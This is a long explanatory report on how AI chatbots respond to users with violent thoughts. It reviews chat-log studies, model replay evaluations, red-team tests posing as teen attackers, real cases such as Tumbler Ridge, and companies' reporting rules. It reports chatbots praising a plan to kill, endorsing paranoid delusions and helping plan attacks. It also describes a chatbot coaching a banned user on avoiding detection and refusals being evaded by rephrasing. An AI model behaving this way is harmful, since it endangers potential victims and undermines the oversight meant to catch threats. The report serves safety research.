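The paper's preprint gives the rate of encouraging violence as 33.3% in its chart and 17% in its main text. The researchers' summary, which cites the version published later in 2026, also gives 33.3%. The 17% is probably the rate of discouraging violence, put in the wrong place. The researchers' formula in effect adds two imaginary messages to the real ones to stop small samples from producing extreme results. If the chatbot encouraged violence after 28 of the 82 messages, the formula gives 28 ÷ 84, or 33.3%. If it discouraged violence after 14, the formula gives 14 ÷ 84, or 16.7%.

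In one extreme case of encouragement, a participant believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. A trial of such a reply would be unethical, so researchers can learn how real people respond to it only from chat logs.

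These percentages are uncertain. Only two of the 19 participants wrote five or more of the violent messages, so the figures may largely reflect how a chatbot answered those two people. Futurism reports that Jared Moore, who led the study, described such conversations as "edge cases" even among these participants. The researchers also used the AI model to label the replies, and it applied the labels too readily. Human reviewers checked ten replies that it had labelled as encouraging violence, ten labelled as discouragement and ten labelled as acknowledgement, and they agreed with only three labels in each group. The labels are more likely to be correct for replies that follow a confirmed violent thought than for replies picked from anywhere in the logs, but all three percentages could still be too high.

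These people are also a poor sample of chatbot users. They came to the researchers because something had gone wrong, and anyone a chatbot had talked out of a violent plan would have had no reason to join a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The study therefore cannot show how often chatbots encourage violence in general.

The researchers also counted how many messages followed each type of message, and compared this with other messages at a similar point in a conversation. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also lasted longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient, exaggerated its abilities or told the user that his ideas were very significant.

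This does not prove that such messages keep people talking, since a user who is already absorbed will both prompt declarations of love from the chatbot and stay longer. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from people with delusional beliefs to model how the influence between user and chatbot builds up and fades. The same approach could help show whether users or chatbots usually lead conversations about violence, but it would need logs from many more users who voice violent thoughts.

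### Replaying old conversations with newer models

Logs show how chatbots replied at the time, but developers need to know how the models they are about to release will reply. *DelusionEval*, by much the same group, tests newer models on the old conversations. The researchers took stretches of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users. For each user message, they gave the new model the stretch up to and including that message and recorded its reply. They kept the original chatbot's replies in the conversation throughout and never added the new model's.

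Another AI model, GPT-5.1, scored every new reply from 0 to 10 on how clearly it showed a particular behaviour. For the behaviours that concern violence, a model's result is the share of its replies that scored 5 or more. The table shows the results for some of the models, with the original chatbots' replies in the last row.

| Model | Discouraged violence | Facilitated violence | Discouraged self-harm |
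|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.0% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 47.4% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 20.6% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.0% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.9% | 3.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.6% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
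| Original replies | 19.1% | 14.6% | 28.0% |

These figures cover every reply in a stretch of conversation that touched on violence somewhere, including replies to messages about other things, so they do not mean that GPT-5.4 left half of all threats unchallenged. Even a perfect model would score well below 100% for discouragement, though nobody has worked out how far below. The comparison between models, whose scores range from 3.6% to 51.0%, is more informative than any single figure.

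OpenAI's GPT-5.4 discouraged violence about seven times as often as the older GPT-4o and almost never facilitated it. But newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 facilitated violence about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and discouraged it slightly less, though the gap between the two models is small enough to be due to chance.

The results also show that a model can score high or low on both discouraging and facilitating violence. Grok 4.20 discouraged violence more often than any model outside the GPT-5.4 family, but it also facilitated violence more often than any other model. A small Qwen model rarely did either. A developer who measured only facilitation would rate the Qwen model as fairly safe, although it almost never discouraged users from hurting people.

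Models can respond very differently to users who voice violent thoughts. When a user demanded a yes-or-no answer on whether a named woman must die, GPT-5.4 Nano answered no and offered to help with lawful, non-violent steps such as writing a complaint. When another user called for a technology executive's blood, a Grok model replied that this was "Not metaphor. Not poetry" but a literal demand, and then justified it.

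Some models may have replied this way because they treated the conversation as fiction. In the reasoning it writes before answering, Qwen3.5-397B, a larger model, often justified going along with the user by describing the conversation as creative writing or roleplay. But these users had often spent hundreds of messages on beliefs they took to be true. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason did not reliably change its results.

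### What happens as the conversation gets longer

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. The more messages it received, the less often it discouraged violence. *DelusionEval* shows this decline only in a chart, but reports that for suicidal users, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. For both kinds of harm together, every extra 100 messages lowered the rate of discouragement by about 4 percentage points. This estimate controls for how often the original chatbot had discouraged harm earlier in the conversation, so the decline was not simply the result of GPT-5.4 copying those earlier replies.

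If this holds for other models, the user who most needs a firm answer is the least likely to get one. The chatbot would be more likely to tell the warehouse worker that hurting Mark is wrong if he mentioned it in his first message than if he mentioned it after a month of evening conversations. A developer who tests only opening messages would overestimate how firmly the chatbot responds to him after that month.

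In another study, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with an invented user who showed signs of delusion, according to 404 Media. Some models became less safe as the conversation went on, but Futurism reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to become firmer. That result concerned delusions and a single invented user, while the decline in discouraging violence was found in 20 stretches of conversation from four real users. Neither result is enough to settle how current models behave over hundreds of messages, so a developer would do better to test each new model than to assume it will stay safe.

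### Why a replay cannot show a conversation calming down

In a replay, the user can't react to the new model. Suppose researchers replayed the warehouse worker's conversation about Mark, and at 9.14 a new model generated a question about what a colleague across the room would have seen. In a real conversation, the question might have changed what he wrote next, but in the replay his next message is still that it was never about staffing, because he wrote it in answer to a different chatbot. A model that would have calmed him by 9.22 receives the same messages about Friday as one that would have made him worse, so the replay can't show the difference in their effects on him.

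A replay is also a harder test than ordinary use, because the original chatbot's replies may push a new model into behaviour it would not normally show. A cautious model would rarely call a user's revenge sacred, but in a replay it may have to continue a conversation in which it appears to have already done so.

In other ways, the test may be too easy. When the researchers replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it facilitated violence in 9.3% of replies, against 14.6% in the original logs. The original ChatGPT may have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the replay left out. But GPT-4o also discouraged violence less often than the original chatbots had, in 7.2% of replies against 19.1%, which suggests a statistical explanation. The researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had clearly shown the behaviour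 they wanted to study, so any second attempt would tend to show less of that behaviour, whether good or bad.

The researchers also replaced names in the logs to protect users, and the substitutes sometimes looked odd in a casual chat. A model might have detected from this that it was being tested. As with the logs, an AI judge scored the replies. In the earlier study, its labels had matched those of the majority of human reviewers only 78% of the time.

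### Posing as a would-be attacker

Researchers can test any public chatbot by posing as users, and the chatbot's own replies shape the conversation. The best-known test of this kind for violence comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that CCDH and CNN created accounts for invented 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The boys hinted at plans for school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The researchers scored 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot if divided equally.

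Eight of the ten chatbots helped the user in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused more often than they helped, but only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses. Character.AI encouraged violence outright in seven cases, and in one it suggested that the user assault a politician he disliked.

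My AI mostly refused to help but, unlike Claude, did not consistently discourage violence. This difference matters because a user who is refused practical help may be just as determined as before and look for it elsewhere. Discouragement at least addresses whether he should act. A test that counted only refusals would have made the two chatbots look more alike than they were.

Some of what CCDH counted as help is debatable. For example, ChatGPT gave a map of a high school campus to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. Anyone can find such a map, so it may have added little to his ability to carry out an attack. But a person who had read the earlier messages would have asked why he wanted it, so the example is still good evidence that the chatbot missed or ignored a warning sign.

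Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, wrote that a user can move within minutes from a vague impulse to a detailed plan. The test supports this claim only in part, because the researchers obtained details that could go into a plan but had no violent impulse to begin with. It therefore cannot show whether a chatbot's replies would have strengthened or weakened one. The invented boys were also close to acting, while most people who voice violent thoughts are far from it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of ten chatbots better reflects those people because it included some who were only curious or aggrieved.

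### Newer models and more realistic users

Companies have released many models since these tests, and the closest equivalent for more recent ones concerns suicide. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had an AI model play six invented people, from a teenage girl to an elderly person, in conversations of 20 turns. Each person appeared at two stages, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan that included a method or a time. Another AI model labelled each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs, and seven protective ones, such as encouraging contact with other people.

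The researchers held 960 conversations with the public versions of companion apps and general chatbots. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, while the general chatbots averaged 5.0. Among the general chatbots, Grok 4.3 did about as badly as the companion apps, averaging 12.0, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 1.4. Even the two safest chatbots showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations. The companion apps were more likely to glorify suicide or move the user towards it once the user had a plan.

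This may not apply to violence, because chatbots seem to handle suicidal users better than violent ones in both the logs and the replays. But researchers could easily borrow the design. They could write one version of an angry man who has violent thoughts but no plan and another who has chosen a day, and see whether the chatbot is firmer with the second. They would also need to check the AI judge more thoroughly. Liao and colleagues asked six experts whether they agreed with the definitions of the harmful and protective behaviours, which shows that the definitions are sensible but not that the judge applied them correctly.

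Such results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, reports that a model completely reversed its behaviour between tests run two months apart through the same developer interface, which programmers use to send messages straight to a model. The model also replied differently in the ordinary chat product. Many automated tests use the interface because it is faster. A company that tests a model this way before release would also need to test the finished product, and repeat the test after every update.

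The test method can also affect how safe a chatbot looks. Claude discouraged the CCDH's invented attackers in 76% of its responses, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's analysts found that it de-escalated more consistently than any other chatbot. In the replays, the three Claude models discouraged violence in only 15 to 20% of replies. The tests used different versions of Claude, and the replay figures include replies to harmless messages, but the conversations also differed. CCDH's users showed an interest in violence early in a new conversation with an ordinary chatbot, while the replayed users were often well into a story about sentient machines and sacred missions that another chatbot had helped them write. A model that discourages violence in the first situation may still fail to do so in the second.

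### Cases in which a user was violent

The cases with the most detailed records seem to confirm the fear that agreeable chatbots make people dangerous. In one, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty, and the court examined the evidence before sentencing him in October 2023. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot called Sarai. Prosecutors said that when he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he wrote that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise".

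Sarai plainly endorsed a violent plan, but Chail seems to have had the plan before he created the chatbot. He created it only about three weeks before he went to Windsor. Earlier in 2021, he had applied for jobs that could have brought him close to the royal family. The judge concluded that he had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. Sarai may have strengthened his resolve in the last few weeks, when a friend might have tried to talk him out of it or called for help. We cannot tell from the record whether he would have stayed at home without the chatbot.

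Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had spent months telling ChatGPT about a conspiracy against him and had posted videos of the conversations online. When he wrote that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him, the chatbot said it believed him. When his mother got angry at him for switching off their shared printer, the chatbot suggested she might be protecting a surveillance device. His mother's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and directed them at her. Soelberg had serious mental health problems before he became attached to the chatbot.

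The conversations that he made public contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself, though OpenAI may hold others that do. If the public ones are typical, a test that looked only at replies to violent statements would have found nothing wrong. The chatbot agreed with his belief that his mother was plotting against him, and such a belief can make violence look like self-defence. A developer who wants to catch cases like this would have to test how a chatbot responds to accusations as well as threats.

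In a third case, federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged a man in December 2025 with stalking and threatening more than ten women in several states. The indictment alleges that he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend, and that it encouraged him to continue a podcast in which he abused women, telling him that the "haters" it attracted were a sign of success. Much of this comes from the man's own statements about the chatbot. Someone accused of stalking has a reason to say that others approved of his behaviour, and users often remember or repeat only the replies they liked. The full conversations would be much better evidence.

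Other cases mainly concern practical help. Security Management cites an analysis of a Finnish school attack in which a 16-year-old used a chatbot for months to work on a manifesto and a plan. A lawsuit over the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, alleges both practical help and sympathy. Help and sympathy are hard to separate, because a chatbot that improves a manifesto may also make its writer feel that somebody takes his ideas seriously.

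### What such cases cannot show

We know about these conversations because someone was violent, so they are poor evidence of whether the chatbot contributed to the violence. Suppose that 100,000 people voice violent thoughts to chatbots that agree with them, and another 100,000 to chatbots that don't. If 10 people in each group attack someone, agreement has made no difference, but reporters will still find 10 attackers whose chatbots agreed with them. If agreement instead calms some people, and only 5 in the first group attack, reporters will find 5 such attackers, and each conversation will look just as damning even though agreement prevented attacks.

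Individual cases prove that widely used chatbots have endorsed a plan to kill and a paranoid belief about a relative, which is reason enough to fix those replies. Cases with known dates, such as Chail's, can also show that the user formed an intention before talking to the chatbot.

Cases in which a chatbot calmed someone are much harder to find, because an attack that doesn't happen leads to no trial and few news stories. The nearest evidence again concerns suicide. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 30 said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. We can't verify these statements, and the students had chosen to keep using Replika, so they were likely to think well of it. Still, a fair account of the app's effects would have to count these reports as well as its telling Chail that his plan was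 wise.

Researchers could get closer to an answer with a case-control study, which epidemiologists use for rare diseases. They would compare the earlier chatbot conversations of people who had committed violence with those of people who had voiced similar thoughts but hurt nobody. As an invented example, suppose that the chatbot had gone along with 24 of 40 attackers and 160 of 400 similar users who were not violent. The odds that the chatbot had gone along would be 24 to 16, or 1.5, for the attackers and 160 to 240, or about 0.67, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Because attacks are rare, this would mean that users whose chatbot went along with them were a little over twice as likely to attack. Such a study could work with a few hundred people, while a trial would need nearly a million.

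The main difficulty would be that users also influence chatbots. A user more determined to commit violence may press harder for agreement and get more of it, so the agreement could result from his determination rather than cause it. To reduce this problem, researchers could match users whose messages were similar until the chatbot's replies began to differ. They could also compare the periods before and after an update that made a chatbot less agreeable, since the update reaches all users, however determined they are.

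Only the companies that run chatbots have enough conversations to check what a chatbot does when users voice violent thoughts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* asks them to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. The borderline cases would be more valuable because they would include people who talked about violence and did not act on it. But researchers could hardly trace what these users did later without identifying people who had confided violent thoughts in conversations they believed were private.

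## Deciding when to refuse, end the conversation or tell someone

A company that thinks a user may be about to hurt someone can't wait until it has found a way to protect users' privacy, as researchers can. Suppose the chatbot asks the warehouse worker whether he means to hurt Mark on Friday, and he writes "I might." The table lists what the chatbot or the company could do, from mildest to most severe.

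| Step | What it may prevent | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking, but decline any help with harm | Practical help to an attacker | He may rephrase the request or take it elsewhere |
| Suggest a crisis service or a trusted person | An act that a calmer hour or some company would have stopped | He may feel that the chatbot is getting rid of him |
| End the conversation | More rehearsal, or another hour of agreement | He is alone with the thought, and can open a new chat |
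| Close the account | Months of using the product to plan | The company may lose sight of him |
| Send the conversation to human reviewers | Mistakes by automated filters | Strangers read what he thought was private |
| Tell the police | An attack, if officers can find him and have grounds to act | Frightening visits to harmless people, and silence from others |

A company can combine these steps, and its staff will usually review a conversation before closing an account. Dukić and colleagues want companies to use the steps short of closing accounts more. The mildest step can be combined with any other except ending the chat or closing the account. For example, a chatbot can refuse to discuss how to hurt Mark and, in the same message, ask what has stopped the man so far.

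Referral is difficult because most crisis lines specialise in suicide. Some services do take calls from people who fear they will hurt someone, such as Britain's Respect Phoneline, which helps people worried about their behaviour towards a partner. But a man with a grudge against his supervisor may not find a suitable service, so identifying a friend or colleague he could talk to may help him more than a helpline number.

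### How people react to refusals and abrupt endings

There seems to be no experiment on how people with violent thoughts react when a chatbot refuses them or ends the chat. The nearest evidence comes from people with milder problems. In a 2024 study, Joel Wester and colleagues showed participants several ways a language model might turn down a request. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals the most frustrating and least useful, and generally preferred replies that steered them towards something the model could do. Steven Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used general chatbots for emotional support. Most valued the conversations, but some had taken the chatbots' safety messages as a rejection when they felt most vulnerable.

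Losing a chatbot altogether can hurt more. When the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023, Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users. Some grieved as they would for a person, and some tried to recreate their companion on another app. These users had done nothing wrong and were unusually attached, but their reaction suggests that a lonely user with a violent fantasy would also look for a replacement.

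Research on social media gives a better idea of what happens after a ban. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but in one, the people who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. A chatbot user has less to lose by moving, since he leaves no community behind. He can also download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, where no company will see what he writes.

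In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end chats with persistently abusive users, but told them not to when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI announced a different approach on October 30, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

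Research on rumination gives OpenAI's plan some support, because a conversation that keeps returning to Mark's face is probably harmful. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often as conversations got longer, so a fresh start might produce firmer replies. But an automatic ending could come just as the man was about to admit that he was frightened of himself. It would be safer for the chatbot to ask directly about his intentions first, then explain why it is stopping and give him someone to contact tonight. Anthropic's rule seems better if he has just written "I might".

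### Tumbler Ridge

The case that has most changed companies' policies began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

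Van Rootselaar opened a second account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had a system for catching banned users who return, but that it discovered this account only after the authorities released her name. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself.

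The public learned more about the conversations in September 2026 from a *Mother Jones* article by Mark Follman, who had reviewed large parts of her ChatGPT history. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), he found that the two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious. When she told ChatGPT what had happened to her first account, it reportedly explained why the system had flagged her and how to keep it from happening again. It sometimes refused or argued with her, but she got round this by repeating or slightly altering her requests. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the *Mother Jones* article does not disclose its sources. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed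 weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report, which alleged that ChatGPT had itself engaged in graphic violent fantasies with her over several months.

If these accounts are accurate, refusals did little good because the chatbot judged each message separately. A person who had refused to discuss an attack would not agree to discuss it five minutes later because the question was introduced differently. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, which would address this weakness if it works.

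It is much harder to say whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack. British Columbia, which has sued OpenAI in California, claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But the police already knew of Van Rootselaar. According to Mother Jones, officers had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and had at one point taken guns from the house and later returned them. The authorities say those were not the guns she used. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily. A report from OpenAI would have added a detailed record of violent fantasies to a file that already contained several warnings. It might have led to another search or assessment, or to nothing.

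The threshold fit the case poorly because eight months passed between the flag and the attack. A reviewer in June could have been right that no attack was imminent, even though the user later committed murder. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of planned violence even when the danger is real. She wrote that the company would refer the June account to the police under the new criteria. Outsiders can't check this without the conversations. The revised rule still refers to imminent violence, which leaves open what reviewers should do about someone who may attack next year.

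OpenAI's decision to ban Van Rootselaar is harder to defend than its decision not to call the police. The company judged her too dangerous to keep as a customer, then left her with no more help or supervision than before. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk. A threat assessor with decades of experience told the magazine that people often get round bans and continue refining their plans. A company can have good reasons to close an account, but it should not assume that this protects anyone else.

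Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April 2026, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Michigan Public, 2026). Families of seven victims sued the same month. Thirty more people who were at the school, including pupils and teachers, filed complaints in a San Francisco federal court on September 2. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

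The suits accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the police and of aiding the attack. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the September complaints also allege the department responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this false and said public relations played no part in such decisions. The courts may establish who decided what, but they are less likely to settle whether the conversations made Van Rootselaar more violent, because that would require knowing what she would have done had they not taken place.

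### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The local television station WCTV later obtained the suspect's ChatGPT conversations from a state's attorney's office. Mother Jones reports that he had written about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court. ChatGPT answered his practical questions about the campus and, minutes before the shooting, about a weapon.

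Most of these messages have an innocent explanation when read alone, because students write about suicide, follow murder trials and want to know when a building is crowded. The messages come much closer to a warning when read together. OpenAI has said it identified the suspect's account after learning of the shooting and gave the information to the police.

OpenAI's account suggests that nobody at the company had connected the Florida messages before the attack, whereas in Tumbler Ridge staff had read the conversations and disagreed about them. A rule requiring companies to pass on threats they know about would have applied to Tumbler Ridge but would have done little in Florida unless the company also had a duty to look for threats. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over the shooting. The state also sued the company in June 2026 for failing to warn users that ChatGPT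 could be dangerous.

### The therapist's duty to protect

People who think AI companies should have to report threats often compare the companies to therapists. The comparison draws on a case from 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he seemed rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. He stopped going to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

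Her parents sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone has a duty to take reasonable steps to protect that person. Those steps may include warning the victim or calling the police. California's legislature narrowed the rule in 1985 to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states now require therapists to act, while others only permit them to break confidentiality.

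One of the judges, William Clark, objected that the rule would cause more violence than it prevented. He argued that if patients could not rely on confidentiality, those who most needed treatment would avoid it or hide their violent thoughts. Griffin Edwards tested this in 2014 by comparing homicide rates in American states as they adopted different rules. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%.

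That figure seems too large. People with serious mental illness commit perhaps a tenth of American homicides, so if the rule affected only them, their killings would have had to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. The rule could also affect patients without a serious illness, but only a small minority of potential killers are in therapy at any time. Many states adopted their rules in the 1980s and 1990s, when homicide rates were changing quickly for other reasons, and a statistical comparison may not have fully removed the effect of those changes. Edwards's result is still a reason not to assume that compulsory warnings save lives.

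Renée Binder and Dale McNiel surveyed trainee psychiatrists in 1996 and found that warning a potential victim had usually done little damage to the relationship with the patient, and had sometimes improved it. The trainees often discussed the warning with the patient. But they could not report on the people Clark was worried about, who had stayed away from therapy altogether.

A chatbot company differs from a therapist in ways that matter both legally and practically. American common law generally does not oblige anyone to protect a stranger from another person's violence. The court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. A company can argue that it has no such relationship with a user, does not diagnose or treat him, and cannot send him to hospital. It may not know his real name. It also has hundreds of millions of users, while a therapist has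 a few dozen patients and will see most of them again next week.

On the other hand, a company like OpenAI already searches conversations for threats, pays people to read them and decides who keeps an account. It has a word-for-word record, which few therapists have. Its product may also have strengthened the intention it detected, which gives it a responsibility that a bystander does not have. These are good arguments for some duty. But if that duty depends on what a company knows, companies would have a reason not to search for threats, since they would only have to report the ones they found.

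### What the companies' rules require now

According to its published rules, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could help someone commit violence, but to answer historical, educational and preventive questions without operational detail. Automated systems flag worrying activity, and trained reviewers read the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case to investigators. Banned users can appeal. Investigators use structured criteria to judge the overall risk, consult mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases, and notify the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others.

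There may be too few people to do this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. Company accounts are another gap. Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through their employers, under terms that largely keep OpenAI from seeing the conversations. One threat assessor told the magazine that most of his half-dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned possible violence at work. If the warehouse worker were complaining about Mark on an account his employer paid for, perhaps no one would review the conversation.

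OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also did not say how many referrals had led officers to a real plan. At 200 a quarter, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, or roughly one per million users, based on Mother Jones's figure of 800 million ChatGPT users. If 10 of every million users went on to attack someone, as in the earlier invented example, 800 referrals would reach only one attacker in ten, even if every referral were correct. OpenAI is evidently not sending the police thousands of names on weak evidence, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is referring the right people.

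Anthropic sets out its main rules for Claude's behavior in a public document called the constitution. In one example, Claude should answer an ordinary question about carving wood, but refuse if the user adds that he wants to kill his sister. Claude may then talk to him about this, and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he claims to be joking. Claude should always be willing to direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk. For now, the constitution largely rules out Claude reporting human misconduct to outsiders on its own initiative.

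Anthropic's staff can report conversations to the police. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) describes two occasions within six weeks when the company did so. In one, a user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa complains that the company has published no threshold for either decision. Leaving the decision to people is sensible, since a model that could call the police by itself might act on jokes it misread. But if only the staff know the rule, users can't know what they risk by confiding.

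Both companies also have to decide whom to tell other than the police. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's, and since July 2026 it has notified them if it deactivates the teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. In April it announced a way for adults to name a trusted contact for times when they may need support. OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) lists invasions of privacy and distress from false alerts among the possible harms. Another danger is that the people closest to a user can be the ones he wants to hurt, as Soelberg's mother was, so a reviewer should check who the grievance is about before alerting anyone. A contact who is not the target can often do things that the police can't, such as staying the night or locking up a gun.

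### Laws on reporting

After Tumbler Ridge, AI companies in Canada still appeared to decide for themselves whether to alert the authorities. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, wrote that no clear legal framework requires them to do so when their systems detect dangerous behaviour. Canadian officials promised national reporting requirements. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urged the government to include consumer chatbots in a new version of an online safety bill that lapsed in 2025.

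The European Union has had a broader rule since 2024. Its Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Lawyers disagree about whether a private chat with an AI model counts as hosted content. In the United States, federal law allows but does not require providers to disclose communications in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI (2026) uses a similar test in its policy on government requests for user data. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts but not for those with violent thoughts, although chatbots appear to handle violent thoughts worse in the chat logs.

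If a law went further and penalised companies for missed threats but not for false alarms, their safest course would be to report almost everything. Officers would then receive thousands of names of people who had lost their temper, with the real threats among them. A narrower duty to report would apply only once trained reviewers had concluded that a threat was credible. The law could also require companies to publish how many cases they review, how many they report and what came of the reports, so that outsiders could judge whether the threshold for reporting was right.

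It would also help if companies could send cases to a threat assessment team instead of a patrol officer. An officer who visits may leave because the person seems polite, as the campus police did with Poddar. A team can ask a school or employer what they have noticed, and arrange treatment or a change of shift. Few places have a team that could take such reports from a chatbot company at any hour.

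### Privacy, and people who stop talking

The privacy objection is partly about innocent people. Michael German, a former FBI agent who campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that the police have often responded badly to reports. Reviewers will also see details of abuse, illness or sexual life that have nothing to do with violence. A government could also demand that a system built to find would-be attackers be used to find protesters instead. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* discusses the general question with Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, a messaging service designed so that its staff cannot read users' messages.

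The objection is also about safety, for the reason Clark gave in 1976. Suppose that a good conversation prevents a share c of the attacks that users would otherwise commit, and that reporting prevents a further share r among those who disclose. Suppose also that a share s of would-be attackers stop disclosing because they know the company makes reports. Without reporting, the company prevents c of the attacks. With reporting, it prevents (1 − s) × (c + r). Reporting therefore prevents more attacks only if

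s < r ÷ (c + r)

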